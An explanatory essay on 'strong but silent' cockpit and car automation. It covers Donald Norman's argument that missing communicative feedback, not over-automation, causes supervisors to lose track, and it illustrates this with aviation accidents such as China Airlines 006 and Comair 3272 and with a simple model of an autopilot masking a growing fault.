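# Strong but Silent Automation and the Case for Communicative Feedback

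## What changes for a person when a machine takes over a control task?

Strong but silent automation can do a great deal on its own but gives the people responsible for it little information about what it is doing. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and especially from research on airliner cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s. In those years computers took over most of the minute-to-minute flying of large aircraft, and the pilots' main job became setting up and monitoring the computers. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributed the resulting problems to poor feedback. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, then at Ohio State University, developed the argument further in the 1990s. Similar questions arise in power stations, chemical plants, operating theatres and cars, wherever a machine is in control and a person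 is responsible for the result.

### The control loop and two kinds of feedback

A driver who wants to hold 100 kilometres an hour on a motorway sees 96 on the speedometer and presses the accelerator a little harder. The speed climbs, and the driver looks again and eases off. This is a control loop, which repeatedly measures the current state (96), compares it with the desired state (100) and makes a correction that depends on the difference. If r is the desired value and y the measured one, the error is e = r − y, and the controller turns e into an action u, here the position of the accelerator. The simplest rule is u = K × e, where K is a fixed number, so a bigger error produces a bigger action. Real cruise controls also add up past errors, which lets the car hold the set speed on a long hill instead of settling slightly below it.

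Cruise control runs this loop without the driver's foot on the pedal. A sensor measures the speed y, the driver sets the target r, and a computer works out the throttle command u. If a brake begins to drag, the computer opens the throttle further and the speed stays at 100. A driver working the pedal would have felt the need to press harder. With cruise control on, the driver sees that y matches r but has to guess u from the sound of the engine.

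Engineers use the word feedback for the measurement that flows back into the comparison. Without this feedback to the machine, the controller could not correct anything. Feedback to the person is the information a human needs to understand both the process and the controller's activity. A controller can hold the speed just as well without providing any of it. Norman explains that so many controllers are like this because a designer who has to automate a function finishes the job once the device performs it, and the device can work without an informed human. The person then lacks communicative feedback, which is information that a machine provides, unasked and in time to be useful, about what it is doing, what it will do next and how hard it is working.

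### From controlling to supervising

When a machine takes over a control task, the person's work becomes supervisory control, which means instructing and watching the machine. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explains the term by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors, while the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments, and receives information. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only processes data for display, or that expands a short command into many detailed ones without checking their results. The two can look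 the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer. If the display leaves something out, the supervisor may have no other way to learn of it.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the person's job into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it while making small adjustments, intervene if necessary, and learn from what happened. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner cycle, intervention leads more slowly to new instructions, and learning informs planning over long intervals. Very little of this resembles steering, because the work comes in bursts and requires more thinking than hand-eye coordination.

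The person also loses information about the process. Norman retells Shoshana Zuboff's description of a modern paper mill, where operators had once walked the floor and could smell, hear and feel the process. Now they sat above it in a soundproof, air-conditioned glass room, and their meters and displays did not give them the same information as being on the floor had. Norman calls this mental isolation and thinks it matters more than the physical distance.

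A person in this position is out of the loop, meaning that they no longer take part in moment-to-moment control and so lack current knowledge of the system. Writers define the term slightly differently. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, uses "out" only for people who have no control over the machine, or no feedback on how it is performing, and places the supervisor "on" the loop, with no direct control but a duty to step in. His example is a coffee maker with a timer, whose owner can sleep all night out of the loop without any problem. If someone had to supervise the brewing, the machine would need to show its current state, and the supervisor would have to know the sequence of states well enough to predict the next change and notice a missed one. Norman, by contrast, counts supervisors as out of the loop. The difference is partly one of wording, but Barshi's version allows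 for a supervisor whose knowledge is up to date.

A person has situation awareness when they notice the relevant facts, understand what those facts mean together and foresee what will happen next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, caution that the term is only a label for several mental activities, such as directing attention and imagining how events will unfold.

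In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the link between this awareness and being out of the loop. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Possible causes included lapses of vigilance, complacency and a change in the feedback people received, but the evidence was strongest for the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the system's answer. Better displays alone may therefore not solve the problem, since people can watch a good display passively too. In a 2000 talk, Endsley said the supervisor's difficulty is having to keep track of both the automation's state and the state of the system it controls.

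*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating a process can make the remaining human job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual. But manual skill decays without use, so a former expert returns to the controls as almost a beginner. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. In manual plants, they may arrive a quarter to half an hour before they take over to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance experiments show that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. The operator must also judge a controller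 that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator can. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### The equipment of an automated cockpit

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from commercial aviation, which Norman chose for his cases because no other industry had documented its operations so well. Four pieces of airliner equipment matter most.

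The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold a target such as a heading or an altitude. In the aircraft Norman discusses, it does so by turning the same control wheels that the pilots use. The autothrottle does the corresponding job for engine thrust. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) describes another control loop behind the autopilot's movements, in which a guidance computer compares the measured position, speed and altitude with the desired ones and issues pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference.

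The flight management system sits above these. It is a computer that holds the planned route and supplies the targets. Pilots type the route into a keyboard-and-screen unit and then engage lateral and vertical navigation, after which the aircraft can move from one target to the next with no further input. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, calls this "strategic operation" in its article *Automatic Flight*. In tactical operation, pilots use knobs and buttons on the mode control panel to set a single heading, altitude, airspeed or vertical speed. Sarter and Woods note that the strategic level suits long stretches of cruise, where plans seldom change, and that pilots drop to a lower level near airports, where they may need to change course or height quickly.

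The fourth item is the set of mode annunciations, short labels on the main flight display that name the settings now in force and those that are "armed", meaning they will take effect when some condition is met. *Recommendation 16-3*, from the US airline training advisory committee ACT ARC, describes them as the crew's information on the status of the automatic systems, specifically the guidance and control functions in use. An annunciation such as "altitude hold" identifies the task but does not show how much correction the autopilot needs to carry it out, which is the quantity u in the cruise-control example.

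### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and how it interprets input. Caps lock, for example, changes the character that a keystroke produces, and the typist may have forgotten turning it on. A mode error happens when someone tries to do something in the way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Sarter and Woods point out that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects at different times.

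They give an example from a computerised cockpit of the time. Pilots used one display to enter either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and the active mode determined which the aircraft would follow. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent at 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on the display. At a ground speed of 140 knots, typical of an approach to landing, 2.5 degrees is about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who wanted the angle but got the vertical speed would descend about four times as fast as intended.

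Early automatic systems had few modes and changed them only on the operator's command, so a mode error occurred only when a person did something wrong. Later systems can also make indirect mode changes, which the operator does not directly command. Some are ordinary and welcome, as when an aircraft reaches its target altitude and switches from climbing to holding level. Others protect the aircraft. On the Boeing 737-300, if too steep a climb or descent pushed the airspeed out of its target range, the automation dropped the vertical speed the pilot had selected and reverted to another mode, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent without any action from the crew. A supervisor can therefore go wrong by doing nothing. Joshi and colleagues consider indirect mode changes an obvious source of confusion, but also a natural consequence of delegating work, which designers cannot eliminate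 without giving up the benefits of automation.

Their own study of a representative guidance system specification shows how tangled the rules can become. They tried to list every way the aircraft could enter roll mode, a default that pilots in that design never select directly. They started with nineteen and found two more when they used software to try to prove the list was complete. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had missed them, so it is hard to expect a busy crew to remember all twenty-one.

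Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace mode confusion to people's inaccurate mental models of how a machine behaves. That leaves open whether the fault lies in the training, the display or rules too complicated for anyone to learn. US regulators are still addressing the problem. The FAA's *AC 120-123* (2022), which advises airlines on managing an aircraft's flight path, devotes an appendix to procedures for mode awareness, the supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation is doing.

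### Human error or too much automation?

By the late 1980s, cockpit automation had a bad reputation despite its good record. New airliners needed two pilots instead of three, burned less fuel, and kept to their schedules in worse weather. Accident rates had also fallen as automation spread, but other things improved in the same years, so the correlation can't show how much automation contributed. People had worried about the equipment almost since it was introduced. *Flight-deck automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) weighed the gains in performance and safety against a list of hazards: equipment failures, setup mistakes, alarms that crews ignored, a loss of flying proficiency, and errors that began with the automation and were made worse by the crew. On October 10, 1989, NASA gathered about thirty specialists in Virginia Beach to discuss the rapid introduction of advanced computers into cockpits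 and air traffic control.

One of two common explanations for trouble in an automated aircraft or plant was human error. On this view, the instruments had worked, but the people in charge had failed to notice the problem or had done the wrong thing. The remedy was better discipline and training, or a design that left people less to do. Bainbridge had met designers who favored giving people less to do, and objected that designers make errors too and that operators still have to do whatever is not automated.

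The other explanation, which Norman describes before giving his own, was "over-automation". On this view, operators before automation had to monitor and control everything, which kept them continually informed about the state of the system. Automation took them out of the loop, weakened their skills and lowered their morale, and then it failed when they most needed it. The proposed remedy was to give some of the work back to them. But Norman also notes that manual operation had serious faults, because it imposed a heavy mental workload and depended on people who could stay alert, accurate and knowledgeable at every moment. Both sides treated the amount of automation as the thing to adjust, though one wanted more of it and the other wanted less.

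## Why did Norman blame missing feedback and not over-automation?

Norman wrote his reply to both camps for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work in June 1989, and it came out in a book the following year. He agreed with the critics of over-automation about the symptoms but not the cause. He argued that automatic equipment works well in normal conditions but can't cope with every abnormal one, so people have to be ready to step in. To do that successfully, they need to know what the system is doing, and in the incidents he examined the crews did not. But a crew can be just as ignorant when a person is flying, and a captain can hand control to someone else and stay well informed, as long as that person talks. Norman concluded that the trouble comes from a lack of continual feedback and interaction.

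The step about knowledge assumes that people understand a machine through a mental model. In Norman's account, they build this model entirely from what he calls the system image. This is the information that reaches them from the equipment, the surroundings and their instructions. Once someone has given an automatic device a command, only feedback can update their model. Without it, they can't tell whether the device received the command, is carrying it out properly or has run into trouble.

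### The fuel leak

Two of Norman's three cases involve an autopilot. In one, from 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a failing engine until it no longer could. The other is from a captain's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people involved in incidents. The captain's aircraft had three engines and a crew of three: himself, a first officer (the co-pilot) and a second officer (the flight engineer), who managed the fuel.

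Shortly after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the gauge for tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft then tended to roll. The second officer came back and reported that fuel was pouring off the wing. By this time the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

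The autopilot had kept the wings level by turning the wheel further as the imbalance grew. In terms of the cruise-control example, the error e stayed close to zero while the correction u increased. Norman thinks the crew would have been alerted if the autopilot had signaled that it was compensating more than usual, or more than when they first engaged it. Instead, they depended on the second officer's remark about the gauge, and without that remark they might have found the leak too late.

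### The captain who did not answer

On the night of June 17, 1979, an Air New England Twin Otter, a small propeller airliner, was approaching Hyannis on Cape Cod in fog. The captain was flying, and the first officer's job included calling out the stages of the approach. According to the account in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first officer said he made seven calls. The last was "100 feet below", meaning 100 feet below the height at which the crew must give up the landing if they can't see the runway or its lights. The captain acknowledged none of the calls. At the last one, the first officer looked outside because he believed the captain had the approach lights in sight. The aircraft crashed into woods 1.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing the captain and seriously injuring the first officer and six of the eight passengers.

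The captain's silence had not worried the first officer because the captain hardly ever answered, although the rules required him to. The captain also often flew low. He was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer, who was in a poor position to challenge him. Norman describes the captain as incapacitated and possibly already dead from a heart attack. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, could not determine conclusively why the crew failed to react, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The NTSB believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired his performance, and it also faulted the crew's coordination.

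Norman gives this case special weight because no automation was involved. The first officer was in the same position as a captain monitoring an autopilot. He was supposed to keep watch while the captain flew, but he received no useful report on how things were going. The crash is evidence that people can fall out of the loop even when machines have not taken over their work.

The Cape Cod case does show that this kind of failure can happen without automation, but it doesn't clear automation of blame in other accidents. Automation could still be the most common reason that crews lose track, and the critics of over-automation need not claim more than that. On Cape Cod the person in control had probably failed, while the autopilot in the fuel leak was working well and hiding a fault elsewhere. In both cases, though, the silence was the same whether things were going well or badly. If the captain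 had usually answered, his first missed reply would have been a warning.

Norman quotes the NTSB on a United Airlines study to show that Cape Cod was not a freak event. In the study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during a simulated approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. First officers were markedly reluctant to take over, and the rest of the crew needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation's *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2005) describes what appears to be the same study, by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, and gives a mean detection time of 1.5 minutes. Crews that had crashed objected that they would not have let it happen in a real aircraft.

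They may have been right about the simulator. The Flight Safety Foundation also reports on more than 1,300 exercises that a researcher named Chapman analysed, again with subtle incapacitation at a critical moment. Observers judged that only ten of these, less than 1 percent, would have ended in an accident. Chapman's crews, though, knew that a pilot would become incapacitated at some point in each drill. The two sets of exercises may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that people interpret silence differently when they have reason to be suspicious of it.

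### Two ways to hand over control

The over-automation view also predicts that people lose track when they give up control. Norman tests this with two thought experiments. In one, a captain turns the aircraft over to the autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. The captain has given up control in both. Suppose an engine slowly loses power or a tank begins to leak. The autopilot compensates, and the crew notice only by chance. The first officer also compensates, but would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Norman thinks that with a first officer at the controls, the crews in his cases would almost certainly have found the problem much earlier.

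Norman has some evidence from real crews. In the fuel leak, the second officer spoke up before he understood what the gauge meant, which prompted the captain to look around the cockpit and find the turned wheel. Norman also cites his colleague Edwin Hutchins, whose study of team navigation found that constant talk within a crew keeps everyone informed, helps train new members and catches errors.

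Norman's comparison of the autopilot with a first officer flying by hand is imperfect because it changes two things at once. The first officer can feel the growing effort in the wheel and can also talk about it. Only the talking helps the captain, who would be no better off than with the autopilot if the first officer kept quiet. Norman assumes that the first officer would speak.

Real first officers often don't speak up. Besco (1990), a retired American Airlines captain and psychologist, explains why in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*. Junior crew members keep quiet because they fear reprisal from their immediate superiors, unless senior management actively backs those who speak up. Taking over is harder still. A captain can take the controls by saying "I've got it", but copilots had no equivalent that the whole industry accepted. For more than 25 years, American's flight manual had made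 first officers responsible for telling the captain whenever they believed the aircraft was in jeopardy. The captain could ignore this advice but had no authority to forbid it.

Norman knew about the social pressure on the Cape Cod first officer, and he credits the useful chatter to "an experienced, socialized crew", not to people in general. In his abstract, he says less carefully that appropriate feedback occurs naturally among human operators. Besco's account suggests that airlines had to produce it with rules, training and protection from reprisal. This weakens the contrast between people who talk and machines that don't, but it supports the broader claim that communication has to be deliberately designed, for human crews as well as for automation.

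### The information was already in the cockpit

Norman blames "inappropriate feedback" in his paper's title, but the information was available in all of his cases. In the fuel leak, the pilots' wheel turned slowly in front of the crew, and any of the three could have seen it. On Cape Cod, the radar positions in the accident record imply a descent of about 1,000 feet a minute, while a normal three-degree approach at 130 knots needs about 700. The NTSB thought the steep path, the descent rate and the high airspeed should have concerned the first officer, but he testified that he had noticed no excessive rate of descent.

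Norman writes that the problems arose because no person or system commented on the information and drew the crews' attention to the trouble, not because information was lacking "in the technical sense". To learn from the wheel, a pilot has to look at it, remember where it was ten minutes ago and realize that its current position is wrong for level flight. A colleague who remarks on the wheel has already done this for the pilot. On this reading, another gauge would not have helped much, because the wheel was already a large, accurate one.

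A footnote in the report describes a small test of this point. While he was writing, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The second officer failed to notice the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Normal cockpit work had drawn his attention elsewhere, and the group concluded afterwards that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable cue anyway. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single session, with no comparison crew whose autopilot announced what it was doing.

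In the footnote, Norman also promises a careful replication and a formal experiment on the two thought experiments. Neither seems to have been published. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Norman, 2016) lists his own articles on the subject, from the 1990 paper to a 2007 book and later essays and papers on cars, and none is the promised study. The central comparison between a silent autopilot and a talking first officer therefore remained a thought experiment in his own work.

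### An intermediate level of intelligence

A program that watched for a turned control wheel would have detected the fuel leak. Norman concedes that any competent computer scientist could write one, and another to watch for unexpected loss of fuel. But the next problem will involve a different system and have different signs, and designers can't write special programs for faults they haven't foreseen.

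Norman works through what a general solution would need. An ordinary control loop keeps some quantity constant but does not detect when this is becoming harder. The autopilot would need a second level to monitor its corrections and detect unusual ones. The fuel gauge is a harder case. A falling level in tank 3 is normal if the engines are drawing from tank 3, but alarming if they are drawing only from tank 2. To tell the difference, a machine would need information about how the crew had set the fuel system and a way to infer what should follow. It would then have to raise the matter as a colleague might, without being annoying. Norman compares existing attempts to a back-seat driver and cites the overuse of alarms as an example of what to avoid. In 1989, long before computers could hold an open-ended conversation, he thought nobody knew how to solve the general problem.

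Norman claimed that automation had reached an "intermediate level of intelligence". It was powerful enough to take over work that people used to do, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a human colleague would. He advised making it either less intelligent or more intelligent. With less automation, pilots make more of the corrections themselves and feel a growing imbalance through the controls. A more intelligent machine might be able to detect its own difficulties and discuss them. At the extreme, a machine that never failed and could handle every situation would not need an operator, so it would not need to give feedback.

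The word "intelligence" covers both controlling an aircraft and keeping people informed, but engineers can improve one ability without improving the other. An autopilot that compensated for a larger imbalance, still without alerting the crew, would be more capable but would leave them uninformed for longer. More intelligent automation therefore helps only if it also communicates better or becomes so reliable that nobody ever has to take over.

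The other half of Norman's advice is closer to his opponents' view than his title suggests. They wanted to give some of the work back to people, and he agrees that removing some existing automation could improve matters. But he argues that the problems people blame on too much automation probably arise because the automation is not powerful enough. He calls this a new irony, in addition to Bainbridge's.

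Norman argues that feedback is missing because the device works without it, which is one of the more persuasive points in the paper. A test flight will show that an autopilot keeps the wings level, but it won't reveal that feedback is missing. The need for feedback becomes apparent only when equipment fails or something unforeseen happens. Norman replies that people should always expect unexpected events in a complex system, even though they can't know which kind will occur. He is also wary of later repairs, because a new warning signal or retraining may fix one problem and create others. He takes the need for such additions as a sign that nobody examined the whole system, including the crew and its social structure, in the first place.

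### How far three cases can carry the argument

Norman selected his cases to make a point, so they can't show how common the problem is. The fuel leak case comes from a voluntary report, and such reports leave out most flights on which an autopilot compensated for something and no harm followed, as well as many on which a pilot glanced at the wheel and dealt with the problem. One example is enough to prove that a crew can lose track without automation. But the paper has no counts, which it would need to show that poor feedback causes more trouble than lost skill or inattention.

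The simulator result has a similar limit, because it describes what happens once a captain is incapacitated. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a pilot became incapacitated or impaired on 47 of about 54 million US airline flights between 1993 and 1998. Two of those events led to nonfatal accidents, and the causes were unsuitable contact lenses and fatigue.

Cases can also turn out to be wrong. In a 2016 paper on partly automated cars, Norman, Hutchins and Steve Casner wrote that the crew and the automation of an Airbus A320 had fought for control in 1988 until the automation flew the plane into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, pointed them to the accident report, according to which the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly at an air show. In a correction, Norman apologized for repeating rumours without rereading the report, and said the change did not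 affect the paper's conclusions. That is probably right, but it suggests that the example had given those conclusions little support.

### The later essays on cars

As automation spread to cars, Norman returned to his old argument several times, but his summaries of it changed. Fifteen years after *Problem of Automation* (1990), he wrote on the paper's web page that it was still relevant, especially to the auto industry. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), he recalled having argued for "no automation or full automation" and against anything in between. This summary keeps the advice about intermediate intelligence but omits the possibility that a machine could remain imperfect and simply communicate better. He also warned that combining adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, with automatic lane-keeping would train drivers to be inattentive.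 For split-second decisions, such as whether to brake or accelerate out of danger, he said that giving drivers the relevant information would not solve the problem because they would have no time to use it.

By 2014 Norman's emphasis had moved further, towards complacency. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a keynote talk to a symposium on automated vehicles, Norman (2014) said that his original paper had found automation most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because supervisors would learn complacency. The word "complacency" does not appear in the 1989 report, which mentions reliance on automation only briefly, as a possible cause of declining manual skill. The talk's central concern is that drivers see the automation work for hundreds or thousands of hours and stop paying attention, and that this gets worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

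Complacency is a different explanation from missing feedback, though the two are compatible. If the crew in the fuel leak lacked only information about the wheel, a better autopilot would have solved the problem. If people stop paying attention because nothing ever goes wrong, the machine also has to regain their attention, and they need time to recover. Norman's remedy in 2014 reflected this. He wanted to keep people involved by having them make high-level decisions throughout the drive, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handled the precise steering and braking. He called this collaboration instead of supervision. He still asked for feedback, especially when the automation was nearing its limits, and gave the example of parking sensors that beep faster as an obstacle gets closer.

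The lessons from aircraft don't transfer easily to cars, mainly because drivers have less time. Norman estimates that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening, and at 60 miles an hour a car travels about 900 feet or more in that time. The second officer in the fuel leak had time to walk to the cabin, look at the wing and come back. A remark about correcting more and more is useful only when the trouble builds slowly enough for somebody to hear it and act.

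## How does a well-working controller hide a growing fault?

A small model shows why a crew can miss a growing fault like Norman's fuel leak for so long, and why the aircraft can move so violently when a person takes over.

### A model of masking

Suppose a disturbance pushes an aircraft into a bank and the autopilot pushes back. Let d be the strength of the disturbance as a share of the autopilot's authority, the largest correction it can apply. If d is 0.6, the autopilot must use 60 percent of its authority to keep the aircraft from rolling. It follows the rule from the cruise-control example, u = K × x, where x is the deviation in degrees of bank, which a pilot can see on the instruments, and u is the correction as a share of authority.

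The aircraft stops rolling when the correction equals the disturbance. At that point K × x = d, so x = d/K. If d grows slowly, the aircraft settles almost at once at each new value, and x stays close to d/K until d reaches 1. The controller is then saturated, which means u has reached its limit.

Let K be 0.5 per degree, so that each degree of bank produces half of the full correction. Let d grow by 2 percentage points a minute. After 30 minutes, d is 0.6 and the bank is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 degrees. That looks like level flight, but the autopilot is already using 60 percent of its authority. At 50 minutes, the bank is 2 degrees and the controller saturates.

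A pilot who watches only the bank sees it increase by 2 degrees in 50 minutes. A pilot with a gauge for u would read 40 percent at 20 minutes and 60 percent at 30, and could then work out that it will reach 100 percent at 50, which gives 20 minutes' warning. In general, the time left is (1 − u) divided by the rate at which d is growing.

After saturation, the aircraft's motion depends on how fast it rolls when nothing opposes the disturbance. This example assumes that a disturbance equal to the autopilot's full authority would roll it at 10 degrees a second. If the autopilot stays connected at its limit, only the excess above 100 percent is unopposed, and the bank grows from 2 degrees to 8 after one minute, 26 after two and 56 after three. If the autopilot disconnects at 50 minutes, nothing opposes the disturbance, and the aircraft immediately starts rolling at 10 degrees a second. If the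 pilot had disconnected it after 5 minutes, the aircraft would have started rolling at only 1 degree a second.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call it a bumpy transfer of control when the crew takes over late or unprepared and suddenly has to handle a disturbance that the automation had been absorbing. One of their examples is uneven lift on the two wings, caused by icing or engine trouble.

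A more precise controller hides the fault more completely. If K doubles, the bank at saturation is only 1 degree, but saturation still comes at 50 minutes. A controller that also adds up past errors, as real cruise controls do, can hold the bank at almost exactly zero until it runs out of authority. Giving the autopilot twice the authority would postpone saturation to 100 minutes, but the pilot would receive a disturbance twice as large. An alarm set at 5 degrees of bank would not help much either, because it would sound about 40 seconds after saturation.

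### China Airlines flight 006

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) includes a flight-recorder timeline detailed enough to compare with the model. On February 19, 1985, the aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board, almost ten hours after leaving Taipei. In light turbulence, the automatic speed control reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. The outer right engine did not speed up with the others and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

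With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. Pilots normally counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot used only the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces on the wings that control roll. It could turn the control wheel at most about 23 degrees.

| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 31% | 2° left |
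| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 87% | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | 100% | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | close to 100% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, returning to centre | autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43, the autopilot went from using less than a third of its authority to using all of it, while the bank changed by about one degree. The aircraft was banked left, away from the failed engine, because that was the only way this autopilot could counter the uneven thrust. The attitude display, which shows bank and pitch, therefore did not indicate that the aircraft was about to roll right. The heading had drifted by only about 4 degrees.

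Unlike in the model, the uneven thrust in the real case did not keep growing after the engine failed. But the aircraft was slowing down, and ailerons produce less force at lower speed. The same aileron deflection produces about a fifth less force at 225 knots than at 251. The disturbance grew as a share of the autopilot's authority partly because that authority was shrinking.

The captain disconnected the autopilot 67 seconds after it had reached its limit, to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed the autopilot's correction. The recorder shows that ten seconds after the disconnection the wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft rolled through a full circle and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the captain had become spatially disoriented and his control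 inputs had probably made things worse. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously hurt, and large parts of the horizontal tail broke off.

### How accurate was Norman's version?

In his one-paragraph account, Norman is right that the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and his figure of 31,500 feet matches the total height lost. His "vertical dive" is an exaggeration, since the nose pointed at most about 69 degrees below the horizon and had come most of the way back up by 30,000 feet.

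A more serious problem is his claim that the crew was unaware of the developing trouble and then had too little time to find the cause. The crew knew the engine had failed. The flight engineer had told the captain, taken out the checklist and tried a restart. The NTSB counted more than three minutes between the engine's loss of thrust and the loss of control, and considered this more than enough time to react. The same engine had also lost thrust on two recent flights, and those crews dealt with it and continued to their destinations.

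The captain already knew the engine had failed, but he did not know how hard the autopilot was working to compensate. A message that the autopilot was close to its limit and needed help from the rudder could have come at 10:13:05, when the wheel was at about 20 degrees. That was 105 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual called for trimming the rudder and disconnecting the autopilot when an engine failed, and he had done neither when the trouble began. But the NTSB also wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". It accepted that the control wheel was not part of the captain's regular instrument scan, and thought he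 would probably have noticed the growing asymmetry if he had been flying by hand.

The investigators also considered whether fatigue and monotony had impaired the captain. It was 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four or five hours after his usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours during a five-hour rest on board. They said impairment was possible but did not find that it had occurred, because he had been alert to the situation as it developed. They made no safety recommendations.

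Norman's explanation fits the period up to 10:13:58, when the instruments that pilots normally scan showed almost nothing wrong. It fits the next 52 seconds less well, because the attitude display, right beside the airspeed indicator, now showed a steepening bank to the right. The captain was concentrating on the airspeed and did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot. The first officer noticed it and told him, but only at about that moment. An earlier message about the autopilot's effort might have kept the aircraft from reaching this point, but the captain's failure to see the bank was a problem of attention, since the display was already showing it.

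### Icing and Comair flight 3272

Ice can build up unnoticed on an aircraft's wings and affect each wing differently. On January 9, 1997, Comair flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer 120, was descending on autopilot through cloud towards Detroit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) found that ice began to degrade its performance four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disconnected. In tunnel tests of similar conditions, the ice formed a rough layer no more than a quarter of an inch thick, which observers often found hard to see. The pilots had probably not noticed any significant ice. They had not used the inflatable rubber boots that crack ice off the wings, and the airline's guidance was to wait until the ice was a quarter to half an inch thick before using them.

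Air traffic control told the crew to slow to 150 knots and then to turn left. The autopilot should have commanded a bank of about 25 degrees at most in such a turn. At about 23 degrees it started moving the control wheel to the right to stop the roll, but the bank kept steepening. The captain pointed out the low speed and called for power. At 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, as designed, because its sensors become less accurate at extreme angles. In less than two seconds the control wheel swung from 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, and the bank went from 45 degrees to about 140, nearly upside down. The pilots responded within a second but could not recover, and all 29 people on board died.

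This was an extreme case of a bumpy transfer of control. The pilots did not have their hands on the controls when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled at more than 50 degrees a second. Simulator tests indicated that until the disconnection, the pilots could have kept control by reducing the wings' angle to the oncoming air. The NTSB concluded that if they had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the growing force needed to hold the turn and responded.

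The investigators compared the Comair accident with an incident on Westair flight 7233, another Embraer 120. The Westair pilots felt the aircraft shudder and disconnected the autopilot themselves, before the bank became extreme. The aircraft rolled from side to side several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. The comparison supports the case for an early handover, but the flights also differed in other ways. The Westair crew had said their deicing boots were on, and their speed had been below target for about three and a half minutes, compared with ten seconds for Comair, so they had more time to notice.

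The probable cause in the Comair report cites the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) inadequate standards for certifying aircraft to fly in ice, and its failure to ensure that airlines used proper deicing procedures and safe minimum speeds. It does not mention the autopilot. The crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps retracted and the airline's unclear guidance on speeds also contributed. Better feedback from the autopilot would not have removed the ice, although masking made the loss of control more sudden and harder to foresee.

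### What the investigators recommended

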